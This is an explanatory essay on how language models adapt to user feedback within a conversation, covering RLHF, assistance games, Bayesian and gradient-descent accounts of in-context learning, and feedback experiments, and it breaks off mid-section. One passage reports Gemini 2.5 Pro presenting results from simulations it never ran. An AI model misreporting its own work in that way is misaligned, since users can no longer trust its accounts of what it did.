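# How language models adapt to people through live feedback in context

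## What does it mean for a model to adapt to someone while they talk?

A language model is a computer program that writes text one fragment at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that developers have trained further to give useful answers. Such a model acquires most of its abilities before release, but its behaviour also changes during a conversation depending on what the user writes.

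Suppose the manager of a block of flats asks a chatbot for a notice to her tenants. A pipe has burst in Mr Osei's flat, and the water will be off on Thursday morning. The chatbot writes four formal paragraphs. "Too long," she replies, "people read these on the stairs." The next draft is two sentences long but names Mr Osei. She tells the chatbot that notices in her building don't name tenants. The third draft is two sentences long and names nobody, and she pins it up. Later in the same conversation, she asks for a notice about the lift. The chatbot writes a short one that names nobody, although she hasn't repeated either complaint.

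The model's *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns input into output, were the same at the end of that hour as at the start. Its *context* had changed. This is the text a model reads before it answers: the operator's instructions, the conversation so far and any notes stored from earlier ones. By the time the manager asked about the lift, her two complaints were part of that text, and the lift notice came out right. A change in behaviour that comes from the context and leaves the weights alone is called *in-context learning*. The shortest of several research definitions collected in the forum essay *In Context Learning: An Alignment Survey* is "the ability to improve performance on new tasks without changing weights". The effect drew attention in 2020 with OpenAI's model GPT-3, and the survey treats it as an open question whether the model is learning in any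 deep sense.

Her complaints are *live feedback*, which is anything a person does while using a model that gives evidence of how well it did. A thumbs-down would also count, as would an edit she made by hand before pasting the text back. Her silence after the third draft is weak feedback, because it probably means the draft was good enough but could also mean she gave up.

### What training before release can know

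Developers do most of their shaping of a chatbot's behaviour before anyone uses it. After training a model on a vast body of text, they show raters two answers to the same request and ask which is better. From many such choices they fit a *reward model*, a second network that gives any answer a score. In the usual formulation, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

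where r is the score, and fitting means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely. The developers then adjust the language model's weights until its answers score well, and freeze them. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is the best-known form of *static training*, in which developers fit the weights to data gathered beforehand and release the model unchanged.

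If six raters in ten prefer the short notice, the best-fitting scores put it about 0.4 above the long one, since ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4. That gap reflects the whole pool of raters and doesn't record what any one person prefers, so tuning pushes the model towards short notices even when the person now typing prefers long ones. Taylor Sorensen, in a dissertation on aligning AI with diverse values, objects that most earlier work treats preferences as uniform, when they vary between people, groups and societies and even within one person.

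We know in some detail whose judgments shaped InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) lists the raters, the OpenAI developers who wrote the raters' instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and the customers whose prompts supplied the training data. It adds that those customers did not represent all users of language models, let alone everyone the models affect. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the raters were 40 contractors hired through Upwork and ScaleAI, who judged answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness under instructions that changed during the project. In an earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), 21 raters answered a voluntary survey. They came from a range of backgrounds but were more likely to be White and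 American, and the researchers thought it important that raters include members of the groups a model will affect. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues argue that treating human values as universal obscures the choice of whose values to capture, and that the resulting systems often privilege a few.

A perfectly representative panel would answer the demographic complaint, but it could not have told the developers that this building's notices hang on a staircase. The model learned that only when the manager typed it. The usual static training also gives a model little reason to seek such facts. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) points out that RLHF rewards a single highly rated reply, which discourages clarifying questions and hedged answers. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) similarly complains that training on static collections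 of text neglects the back-and-forth through which a model could learn to use corrections. It argues that developers should train this skill deliberately.

### Where a lesson can live

Once the manager has made her point about names, the lesson can be stored in the current conversation, in the system's memory (notes it saves from earlier conversations and adds back to the context), or in the model's weights.

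| | Current conversation | Stored memory | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | The next reply | The next conversation, once the system has saved a note | Only after a training run |
| Persistence | Until the conversation ends or outgrows what the model can read | Until someone deletes or overwrites the note | As long as that version stays in use, and usually for everybody who uses it |
| Reversibility | Easy: she takes it back or starts afresh | Easy, if the product lets her delete notes | Hard: developers must retrain, or restore an older copy and lose whatever it learned since |
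| Inspection | She can scroll up, though the operator's instructions may be out of sight | Possible, if the product shows its notes | Not by reading: the lesson is spread over a great many numbers |

Memory works more like the conversation than like a change to the weights. A stored note has no effect until the system puts it back into the context, where it works by in-context learning like everything else there. If the lesson stays only in the conversation, the manager will have to repeat it next month. A weight update would save her from repeating it, but would probably also apply her building's custom to people who have never been there. Experiments can show how well notes and weight updates work in practice, but this difference in who is affected holds whatever the results.

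Inspection is also less useful than the table suggests. The manager can scroll up and see exactly what she wrote, but not how the model interpreted it. For instance, she can't tell whether the model would now leave Mr Osei's name off a letter addressed to him.

### The assistance game

Before ChatGPT existed, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave a formal account of what the manager and her chatbot are doing. It describes an *assistance game*, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a quantity θ (theta) that stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a prior, a spread of probabilities over the possible values of θ, and narrows it by watching what the human does.

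The name distinguishes it from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches a person act and infers the goal that would make those actions sensible. That method assumes the person is just doing the task. In the assistance game, the person and the robot both get more reward when the robot is better informed, so she has a reason to teach and it has a reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that, for the best pair of strategies, the only information about the past the robot needs is its current belief about θ.

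One version of the game is much like static training, with a learning phase in which both players act and then a deployment phase in which the robot works alone. In the paper's example, the human and robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple 1 − θ, and at the start the robot considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips when it is above 2/3. If the robot sees one of each, its average estimate is θ = 1/2, and it makes 50 of each. For a human whose θ is 0.35, that batch is worth 50, while 90 staples would have been worth 58.5. One more piece of feedback would have corrected the robot's choice, but the human can't give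 any after the learning phase ends.

She can limit the damage by teaching well. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each only when θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. At θ = 0.49, one of each is worth 1 to her, slightly less than the 1.02 she would get from two staples, but the robot then makes a batch worth 50 instead of 45.9. The manager's remark about the stairs was similar, because "too long" would have been enough to fix the draft, but the reason also helped with the next one.

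One weakness of the theory is that it treats θ as fixed, although people change their minds during a conversation. Another is that the robot needs a model of how people's behaviour relates to what they want. Rachel Freedman, a safety researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, notes that random noise in people's behaviour does little harm, but a systematic bias that the robot doesn't know about can lead it to infer the wrong values.

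### Can a frozen chatbot play?

Freedman also debated on a forum whether any of this applies to chatbots. A post had described ChatGPT as a player in an assistance game, with the user supplying the reward by ranking candidate answers. Freedman objected that, according to OpenAI's announcement, people ranked answers only during fine-tuning, the stage that adjusts the weights before release. ChatGPT would then carry the values of the contractors who did the ranking into every later conversation, whereas a key benefit of assistance games is that the machine keeps updating "without freezing for deployment". The poster accepted this distinction but replied that ChatGPT could still learn a user's preferences in context, and so keep updating after release.

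Freedman was right about the ranking, but the reply still holds, because the theory doesn't require the belief about θ to be stored in the weights. A network can therefore keep learning what a particular person wants after its training ends. Laidlaw and colleagues demonstrated this outside language with an assistant for the building game Minecraft. They trained it with a simulated player and hid from it which of more than 10^400 possible structures the player wanted. The trained network predicts the goal from the history of moves. In one episode, the assistant builds a house's walls too tall. The player breaks a single block, and the assistant works out the right height and removes the other extra blocks. Human players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert.

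That network was trained on tasks where helping meant finding out a hidden goal, and an ordinary chatbot mostly lacks such training. This difference seems to matter more to the exchange than the freezing does. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how developers might train a chatbot the same way. One language model would get a written task and play the user, the assistant would talk with it over many turns, and another model would judge at the end whether the assistant completed the task.

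Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, leave the weights alone and build the game around an existing model. The hidden θ becomes a description of the user's intent in plain language, and after each message the assistant revises its belief b by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) ∝ old b(θ) × P(message | conversation so far, θ).

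An intent becomes more likely if someone who had it would be likely to write the user's message. For example, a person who wants all her notices short is more likely to mention the stairs than a person who wants only this one trimmed. Their version also lets the user correct a finished answer, whereas earlier work on clarifying questions generally ended the conversation at the answer. In their tests, with language models playing the users, reasoning models without this added procedure were poor at judging when a question was worth asking, and they asked fewer questions as they reasoned more. The forum reply is therefore right that a released chatbot can update on what a user writes, but this does not mean that the chatbot keeps track of what it has yet to find out.

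### Facts, preferences and norms

The assistance game has one human, who is right by definition about θ, which represents what that human wants. But people can be wrong about much of what they tell chatbots.

Some feedback concerns a *fact*. If the manager writes that the 14th is a Thursday, the model should check a calendar rather than defer to her because she is the customer. It should accept the correction if she is right and politely tell her if she is wrong. Other feedback, such as "too long", expresses a *preference*, which is what one person wants from the model. She is the authority on her own preference, so the model only has to work out how broadly it applies.

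Her remark about naming tenants reports a *norm*, a standard of acceptable behaviour that a group shares and enforces. She may be right about her building, or she may be mistaken or presenting her own taste as a house rule. Mr Osei also has a stake in the answer, although he took no part in the conversation. Her report deserves weight as evidence, and it is enough for a notice on a staircase. With more at stake, a model should hear from other members or observe what the group rebukes and what it lets pass, though that behaviour is harder to learn from.

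Norms also restrict how a model may learn preferences. Griffiths and co-authors ask how an AI system could learn any individual's values quickly without violating societal standards of acceptable behaviour while it is still learning. The reasoning behind the two-player game no longer holds once several people's wishes count. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves many humans with differing wants, and points out that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply to it, so people may misreport what they want in order to steer the result. In the case it analyses, each human first demonstrates a preference by choosing among options, and the robot then maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs. A person who misleads the robot must therefore accept a worse option during the demonstration, and the paper explores how far this keeps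 people honest.

People don't label their feedback as a factual correction, a preference or a local convention. When the manager says "The date is wrong," she could mean that the 14th is not a Thursday, that she likes months spelled out, or that everyone in the building writes the day before the month. A model that treats all feedback as preference will put a false date on the notice because she asked for it, and one that treats it all as factual claims will argue with her about how long her notice should be.

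## How can feedback change behaviour when the weights stay fixed?

The weights define a procedure for turning a context into a next word. A complaint such as the manager's "too long" becomes part of the context, so it can change the output while the procedure stays the same.

### From a complaint to the next word

A language model splits its context into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector. Nearly all current chatbots are *transformers*, networks that pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer begins with a step called *attention*. The model uses each token's vector to compute three more, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with its own key and the keys of earlier tokens, and converts the resulting scores into proportions that add up to one. It then blends the values in those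 proportions and adds the blend to the token's vector. The rest of the layer transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the latest token's vector to score every token it could write next, and converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, adds it to the context and repeats the process.

Suppose the chatbot has written two sentences of a notice and can stop or go on. Without the complaint "too long" in the context, stopping scores 1 and going on scores 3, so the probability of stopping is e^1 / (e^1 + e^3) ≈ 0.12. With the complaint in the context, attention carries information from those words into the latest vector. If that raises the score for stopping to 5, the probability of stopping rises to about 0.88.

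Reading a context has exactly the same effect as a temporary change to the weights, as Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove. In the simplest case, let a(x) be the output of attention for token x without the context, a(C, x) the output with context C, and W the weight matrix that the model applies next. Then

W · a(C, x) = (W + ΔW) · a(x), where ΔW = W (a(C, x) − a(x)) a(x)ᵀ / ‖a(x)‖².

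The equation means that a hypothetical model with weights changed by ΔW and no context would produce the same output. The real model never computes ΔW, which differs from token to token and vanishes when the complaint leaves the context. The equation doesn't explain why a complaint about length should produce shorter notices, since the same algebra holds for a network with random weights.

### Inferring who is writing

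One explanation is that the model infers what kind of text it is in the middle of. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that documents are coherent. A biography tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that predicts the next word well must in effect work out that it is reading a biography. The same skill lets GPT-3 continue "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" with "Polish". In symbols,

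P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt),

where the sum runs over *concepts*, the hidden properties of documents that the model learned in training. Examples in the prompt shift probability towards the concepts that would make them likely.

A user's taste can play the part of a concept. Suppose a chatbot starts with a probability of 0.3 that a user wants brief answers. A user who does will call a typical answer "too long" with probability 0.6, and a user who doesn't will do so with probability 0.1. After one complaint, Bayes' rule gives

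P(wants brief answers | complaint) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72.

If she then says the same about an answer to a different question, 0.72 replaces 0.3 as the starting probability, and the result is about 0.94. The calculation is easier with odds, which start at 3 to 7. Each complaint multiplies them by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Silence is also evidence, because if she hadn't complained about the first answer, the odds would have been multiplied by 0.4/0.9, and the probability would have fallen to 0.16.

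The second complaint multiplies the odds by the full factor of six only if it is independent of the first, given what she wants, and two complaints about the same answer aren't independent. The answer may have been so long that anybody would have objected, and someone who objects and sees no improvement will probably object again, whatever her general taste. If the chance of a repeat is 0.9 for users who want brief answers and 0.8 for the rest, the second complaint multiplies the odds by only 1.125 and moves the probability from 0.72 to 0.74. It is strong evidence that this answer still needs fixing, but adds little evidence about how she likes answers in general.

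Xie and colleagues prove that, given enough examples, a model of this kind makes the best possible predictions. The proof assumes that the right concept appeared in training and that the text it tends to produce differs enough from the text other concepts produce. To test the idea, they trained small networks on artificial text from five random generators, each with its own patterns. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when all the training text came from a single generator, or when the examples came from generators not used in training.

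*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that this result is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language. Whether real models update like this on ordinary text is an empirical question.

### How closely real models follow Bayes' rule

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested *base models*, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants. One test measured how much "I prefer reading social observers" raised the probability that the writer's favourite author was Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare. The paper compared this shift with the shift Bayes' rule required, given the probabilities the same model assigned to the evidence. In the models it tabulates, the shift went in the right direction in 64 to 76 per cent of cases, and larger models were generally more consistent. But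 the shifts were too small in all the models. The slope of actual against required shifts, which should be 1, was between 0.30 and 0.48. At the slope of 0.46 found for an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model, one complaint would raise the chatbot's probability from 0.3 to about 0.49 instead of 0.72.

For a model that starts out strongly disinclined to do something, the effect of evidence can look even weaker at first. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, filled the context of a small chat model with up to 128 questions answered in the manner of a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question the same way. Their formula for the log of the odds after N examples is

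log-odds = b + γN^(1−α),

where b reflects the prior, γ is the strength of the evidence and α makes each further example count for less. The full version also covers direct interventions on the model's internal activations, and its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on held-out data.

With b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability of the new behaviour starts at 0.02 and rises to only 0.05 after one example and 0.12 after four, then reaches 0.5 after 16 and 0.88 after 36. A user correcting an ingrained habit might conclude after four attempts that her corrections weren't working, when the probability was still on the early, flat part of an S-shaped curve. The formula's discount is cruder than the one for repeated complaints because it depends only on the number of examples, not on whether they overlap.

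Other tests count against the Bayesian account. A Bayesian learner can't gain information from its own guesses, so if it invents more data and then makes a prediction, that prediction should on average be the same as before. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested this property in GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models using simple synthetic data. The property held over short runs of invented data, but the predictions drifted over longer runs. If the same happens in conversation, writing a long reply could shift a chatbot's estimate of what the user wants before the user responds.

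The order of the evidence also affects how a model responds, whereas under Bayes' rule it should make no difference unless the order itself carries information. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) reports that a language model could reach different conclusions when the same observations were reordered, while a standard Bayesian method reached the same conclusion each time. In the small networks of Xie and colleagues, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent. In a conversation, though, order often does carry information. A user who writes "shorter" and later "more detail" probably wants the later instruction followed, so sensitivity to order isn't always a fault.

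In the newest test, how well models updated their beliefs depended a lot on whether they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models a made-up classification problem with eight kinds of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt supplied the prior and every probability needed for the update. They also had models play Twenty Questions about animals, and compared each model's beliefs with the ones its own judgments implied. Without reasoning, all five open models tested departed far from Bayes' rule. On average, they ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the right answer than an ideal Bayesian player. With reasoning switched on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answer on the simple protein task. On a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported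 results from simulations it had never run, but it matched the ideal player once it could run code.

A model that reasons should therefore be able to do the arithmetic in the "too long" example. But a chatbot isn't given the 0.6 and the 0.1, so it has to estimate how different people complain. The protein task didn't test that, and Twenty Questions tested only whether a model was consistent with its own estimates.

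### A learning algorithm inside the network

Another explanation is that a transformer runs a small learning procedure on the examples in its context. Developers usually train networks by *gradient descent*, which measures the error on some examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) shows that a simplified attention layer can produce the prediction a model would make after one step of gradient descent, without changing any of the transformer's weights.

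Suppose the context contains two examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and the model must complete 3 → ?. A learner that fits y = wx and starts from w = 0 takes one step to

w = (η/2) × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 5η.

With a step size η of 0.4, w is 2 and the prediction is 6. Attention can produce the same prediction. Multiplying the query, 3, by the keys, 1 and 2, gives scores of 3 and 6. The values are the answers, 2 and 4. Weighting each answer by its score gives 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30, and multiplying by η/2 gives 6. The results agree because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. This version of attention skips the step that turns scores into proportions.

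Networks that von Oswald and colleagues trained on such problems behaved almost exactly like gradient descent, and some ended up with weights that matched the construction. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, trained fuller transformers on similar problems. When the data had no noise, the predictions matched ordinary least squares, the textbook way to fit a line. As the networks grew wider and deeper, their predictions approached those of an ideal Bayesian. The Bayesian and learning-algorithm accounts can therefore both be true, because Bayes' rule defines the best answer and the algorithm approximates it. The two accounts differ on unfamiliar tasks. An algorithm that fits examples should be able to fit a pattern absent from training, while a model that only selects among known concepts shouldn't.

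The evidence for learning algorithms comes mostly from small networks that researchers trained on the same kind of problem they then tested. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that language models aren't trained this way. The hand-built solution for gradient descent would need some weight matrices to be more than 99.99 per cent zeros, and LLaMA's have far fewer. The order of the examples also affected LLaMA's answers, whereas it makes no difference to ordinary gradient descent, which averages over all of them. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis. Dherin and colleagues caution that one can rewrite any series of additive weight changes, including those in their own result, as gradient descent on some suitably chosen error, so the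 rewriting alone is little evidence that a model learns by gradient descent.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, bring this approach closer to live feedback by considering a context that contains the model's earlier outputs and their scores, much as a conversation might contain several drafts and a rating for each. They prove that attention can combine the outputs in proportion to their scores, like a basic reinforcement learning method that makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions. The proof shows that a transformer could learn from ratings in this way, but not how much released chatbots do.

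### Recalling what training already taught

Examples may also just remind a model of a task it already knows. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) separated this effect from learning. They used 16 classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and gave models examples with correct labels, random labels, or arbitrary symbols in place of the labels. With random labels, a model can still recognise that the task is to judge sentiment, but it can't learn the right answers from the examples. When the labels are symbols, it has to use the examples to learn which symbol goes with which kind of review.

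Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about ten points after eight examples with random labels. Larger models and more examples barely improved performance with random labels, but both helped when symbols were used in place of the labels. With 16 symbol examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well as they did with correct labels. These gains were smaller on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The results suggest that small models recognise tasks, while large ones can also learn new pairings. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that learning new pairings might itself be an advanced kind of recognition, in which the model maps the symbols back onto concepts it already has.

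There is some direct evidence of recall. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) examined whether a label in an example calls up the name of the task inside the model, as when "Berlin" after "Germany" triggers "capital". It did for some datasets but not others. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that recognition and learning compete during training, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning.

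Recall and Bayesian inference overlap heavily, since the model of Xie and colleagues works by selecting something it learned earlier. Evidence from large models suggests that they do more than select, but that selecting is easier. Feedback should therefore work quickly when it picks out a familiar behaviour. A chatbot's training data includes many short notices, formal letters and texts without names, so a single remark can be enough to get the chatbot to produce one.

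Feedback should work poorly when it requires something unfamiliar. Suppose the building's notices have coloured borders that follow a private code, and the manager only tells the chatbot whether each border is right or wrong. The chatbot would have to work out the code from her verdicts, like the models that had to learn what the symbols meant, and one or two verdicts won't be enough. If she explains the code in plain words, the task is probably much easier, because the chatbot has followed many written rules before. A behaviour can also be familiar but very unlikely at first, like the personas that Bigelow and colleagues tested, and may then take many examples to elicit. Developers can train a model to use feedback better, so these limits may change between generations of models.

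### Assistants made from examples

An early case of selection came from base models, which have had no training as assistants. When asked a question, such a model may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) gave the 13-billion-weight base version of Llama 2 an average of 9.4 examples of requests and good answers before each new request. A search program picked the examples from a pool of 9,716 for their similarity to the request. On 300 test prompts, GPT-4 compared the results with those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions.

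| Model | Wins against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 base, no examples | 11.4% |
| Llama 2 base, about 11 random examples | 62.9% |
| Llama 2 base, about 9 relevant examples | 78.4% |
| Llama 2 Chat, tuned by its developer | 84.1% |

Random examples alone produced about three quarters of the improvement. They couldn't have taught the model much about the particular requests, so they must mostly have shown it what sort of document to continue. The results were less reliable on safety. When a prompt asked for a brutal insult full of swearing, the model sometimes refused and sometimes complied. The examples retrieved for that prompt mixed refusals with ordinary helpful answers, and Han suspects this mixture caused the inconsistency.

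In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) gave a smaller Llama 2 base model a fixed set of examples. On 434 controversial questions, GPT-4's average rating of its helpfulness rose from 2.21 to 4.00 out of 5, compared with 4.78 for the tuned version. Depth improved less, from 1.49 to 3.18, compared with 4.48 for the tuned version. When Lake and colleagues chose better examples and added hints about the content, the base model's answers resembled the tuned model's as closely as the tuned model's answers resembled one another. The hints revealed part of what the answers should contain, but the result still suggests that tuning mostly selects behaviour the base model could already produce.

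These experiments show how much text alone can change a model's behaviour while its weights stay fixed, but they provide much less evidence about learning from corrections. Nobody reacted to a bad answer, and Han left conversations of more than one turn as an open question. The examples were also complete, good answers chosen beforehand, so the model could copy their form. A model told only "too long" has no shorter notice to copy. It has to work out what was wrong with its own draft and write a better one, which the base models in these experiments never had to do.

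## Do models use corrections when there is a right answer?

Maths problems and quiz questions are a good test of whether a model can use feedback to improve its answer. Researchers can check the next attempt against an answer key, and they can make sure the feedback is mostly sound, so vague or mistaken feedback can't explain every failure.

### Ten attempts, with help from a model that has the answer

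Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave five models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, up to ten attempts at each question. After a wrong answer, the model got feedback and then saw the question again, along with all its earlier answers and the feedback on each. With the simplest feedback, the model learned only that its answer was wrong. In a richer version, the model received the correct answer in a separate step and wrote a critique of its own failed attempt. In the richest, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the critique from the same materials, including a worked solution where one existed. The critic had instructions not to reveal the answer, and a filter masked the answer if it appeared anyway.

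Better feedback helped a lot. With GPT-4.1 mini's critiques, Llama 4 Maverick ended at 73.3 per cent on AIME, an American maths competition for school students, and 96.5 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With only a verdict on its answers, it ended at about 47 per cent on AIME and about 86 per cent on GPQA.

That 86 per cent is worse than it looks, because GPQA questions have only four options. Suppose a model missed every question at first and then guessed at random on its nine remaining attempts. Its chance of never picking the right option on a given question would be 0.75^9 ≈ 0.075, so it would end above 92 per cent. If it never repeated a wrong option, it would reach 100 per cent. On two other multiple-choice tests, Jiang and colleagues found that models often kept returning to one or two options after being told that these were wrong.

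Even with the best feedback, scores rose quickly for two to four attempts and then flattened out. The researchers compared the scores with a ceiling, the accuracy a model would reach if it made full use of the feedback it got. After ten attempts, the best models were still 15 to 25 points below the ceiling on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gap there is roughly five to seven problems. On an arithmetic task that altered the rules by applying base-16 multiplication to ordinary numbers, no model scored above 20 per cent.

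Poor feedback explains only some of these failures. Another model, o4-mini, sorted the problems that Claude 3.7 never solved, with and without extended reasoning, by cause. It attributed between 63 and 100 per cent of them, depending on the test, to *feedback resistance*, meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but the answers did not incorporate it. The share was 100 per cent on AIME and about 72 per cent on the trivia questions, where o4-mini attributed most of the rest to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96 per cent of the labels in a sample.

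The label "resistance" covers models that try to follow the advice but can't do the maths, as well as stubborn ones. Holding out also isn't always a mistake. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 4 Scout had to pick the crop that began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also called the Green Revolution. It chose wheat and cited the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. The feedback urged it to find the crop that really came first but gave no evidence against wheat, and it chose wheat again. Many histories of the Green Revolution begin with Borlaug's wheat, so a model that changed its answer here would have been responding to pressure more than to reasons.

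The researchers tested several possible causes of the plateau and found no support for any of them. Models that were more confident in their first answer, measured by the probabilities they gave its words, weren't harder to correct. The fame of the people and things in a question, measured by Wikipedia page views, made no consistent difference, and the number of steps in the solution made little. Different models got stuck on different questions, so a few impossible questions can't explain the plateau. Adding randomness to the models' choice of words made their answers more varied but barely improved the scores. Drawing 25 answers at a time and discarding those the model had already tried helped more, but scores still ended below the ceiling.

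### How much comes from simply trying again?

Ten attempts at a task would raise a model's score even without feedback, so a rising score doesn't prove that the model used its feedback. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of feedback from that of repeated attempts in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* They used thirteen open-weight models, which anyone can download, including Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. The models had between one billion and 120 billion weights each. Every model played both student and teacher. The teacher usually didn't have the answer, although on the programming and grid puzzles it saw a report of what had gone wrong.

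The table gives the average number of percentage points that students gained between their first attempt and their tenth.

| Test | Trying again without feedback | Feedback from the same model | Feedback from the best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (competition maths) | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Linguini (rules of unfamiliar languages) | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
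| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Trying again accounts for about half of what students gained with the best teacher. The other half probably overstates what feedback adds, because each student's "best" teacher was the most successful of thirteen, and some of that success will have been luck. Because retrying alone can raise scores, the 27-point difference on AIME between the bare verdict and the full critique is a better measure of what Maverick gained from the critiques than its total improvement over ten attempts.

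Gains depended much more on the student than on the teacher. The student's identity explained 77 to 97 per cent of the variation in gains and the teacher's explained 1 to 12 per cent, although the same thirteen models filled both roles. Skill at the task was also a poor predictor of skill at using help. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B beat the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on the first attempt in three of the four tests, but Gemma usually gained much more and finished ahead. Models that solved more problems weren't reliably better teachers either. When two models taught the same student, the weaker solver taught better in 29 to 41 per cent of comparisons.

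The first attempt after feedback brought 31 to 58 per cent of the total gain, and the first five attempts brought 71 to 87 per cent. If a user's fourth correction has failed, a tenth is therefore unlikely to help much.

For any one student, though, the content of the feedback can make a large difference. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, had an AI agent write regular expressions, short patterns for matching text, from descriptions in English. Within four turns, the agent solved 23 per cent of 30 tasks with feedback that only reported an error, and 27 per cent with a general request to correct itself. It solved 90 per cent when the feedback included a counterexample, a piece of text that its pattern had wrongly accepted or rejected. The test was small, but the agent solved 27 tasks with counterexamples and 7 with error reports.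 The model can check its next pattern against a counterexample, whereas from an error report it mostly learns that it should try something else.

### Training a model to take correction

If the student is the bottleneck, developers could train it to use feedback better. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*. They first tested how well GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models used hints from a teacher that had information they lacked, such as a reference solution. Checks suggested that the teacher revealed the solution in only 0.3 per cent of cases. The larger Gemini models tended to do better than the smaller ones. GPT-5 consistently beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, even on HardMath2, a set of graduate-level applied maths problems on which the two had started with similar scores. All four models still left many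 problems unsolved after repeated feedback.

The training method, Reinforcement Learning with Language Feedback (RL2F), turns problems with known answers into conversations. The teacher can be a copy of the student, because it needs only the answer, not superior ability. One of the paper's test conversations has the same form as a training episode:

1. The student has to work out how the solution of a differential equation behaves as x − t becomes very large. It answers −1/(x − t), which is wrong.
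2. The teacher explains that the student shouldn't have assumed that the solution tends to zero. The student looks for solutions that tend to some other constant and answers (√5 − 1)/2, which is also wrong.
3. The teacher objects to the form the student had assumed for the solution. The student looks again at solutions that tend to 1 and answers 1 + 1/√(x − t), which is correct.

In training, an automatic checker would end the episode there with a reward of 1. If the student had run out of turns first, the reward would have been 0.

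The training then adjusts the student's weights to make successful conversations more likely. A companion study, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, sets out the arithmetic. The student has eight separate conversations about the same problem, and each one gets the score

A = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight.

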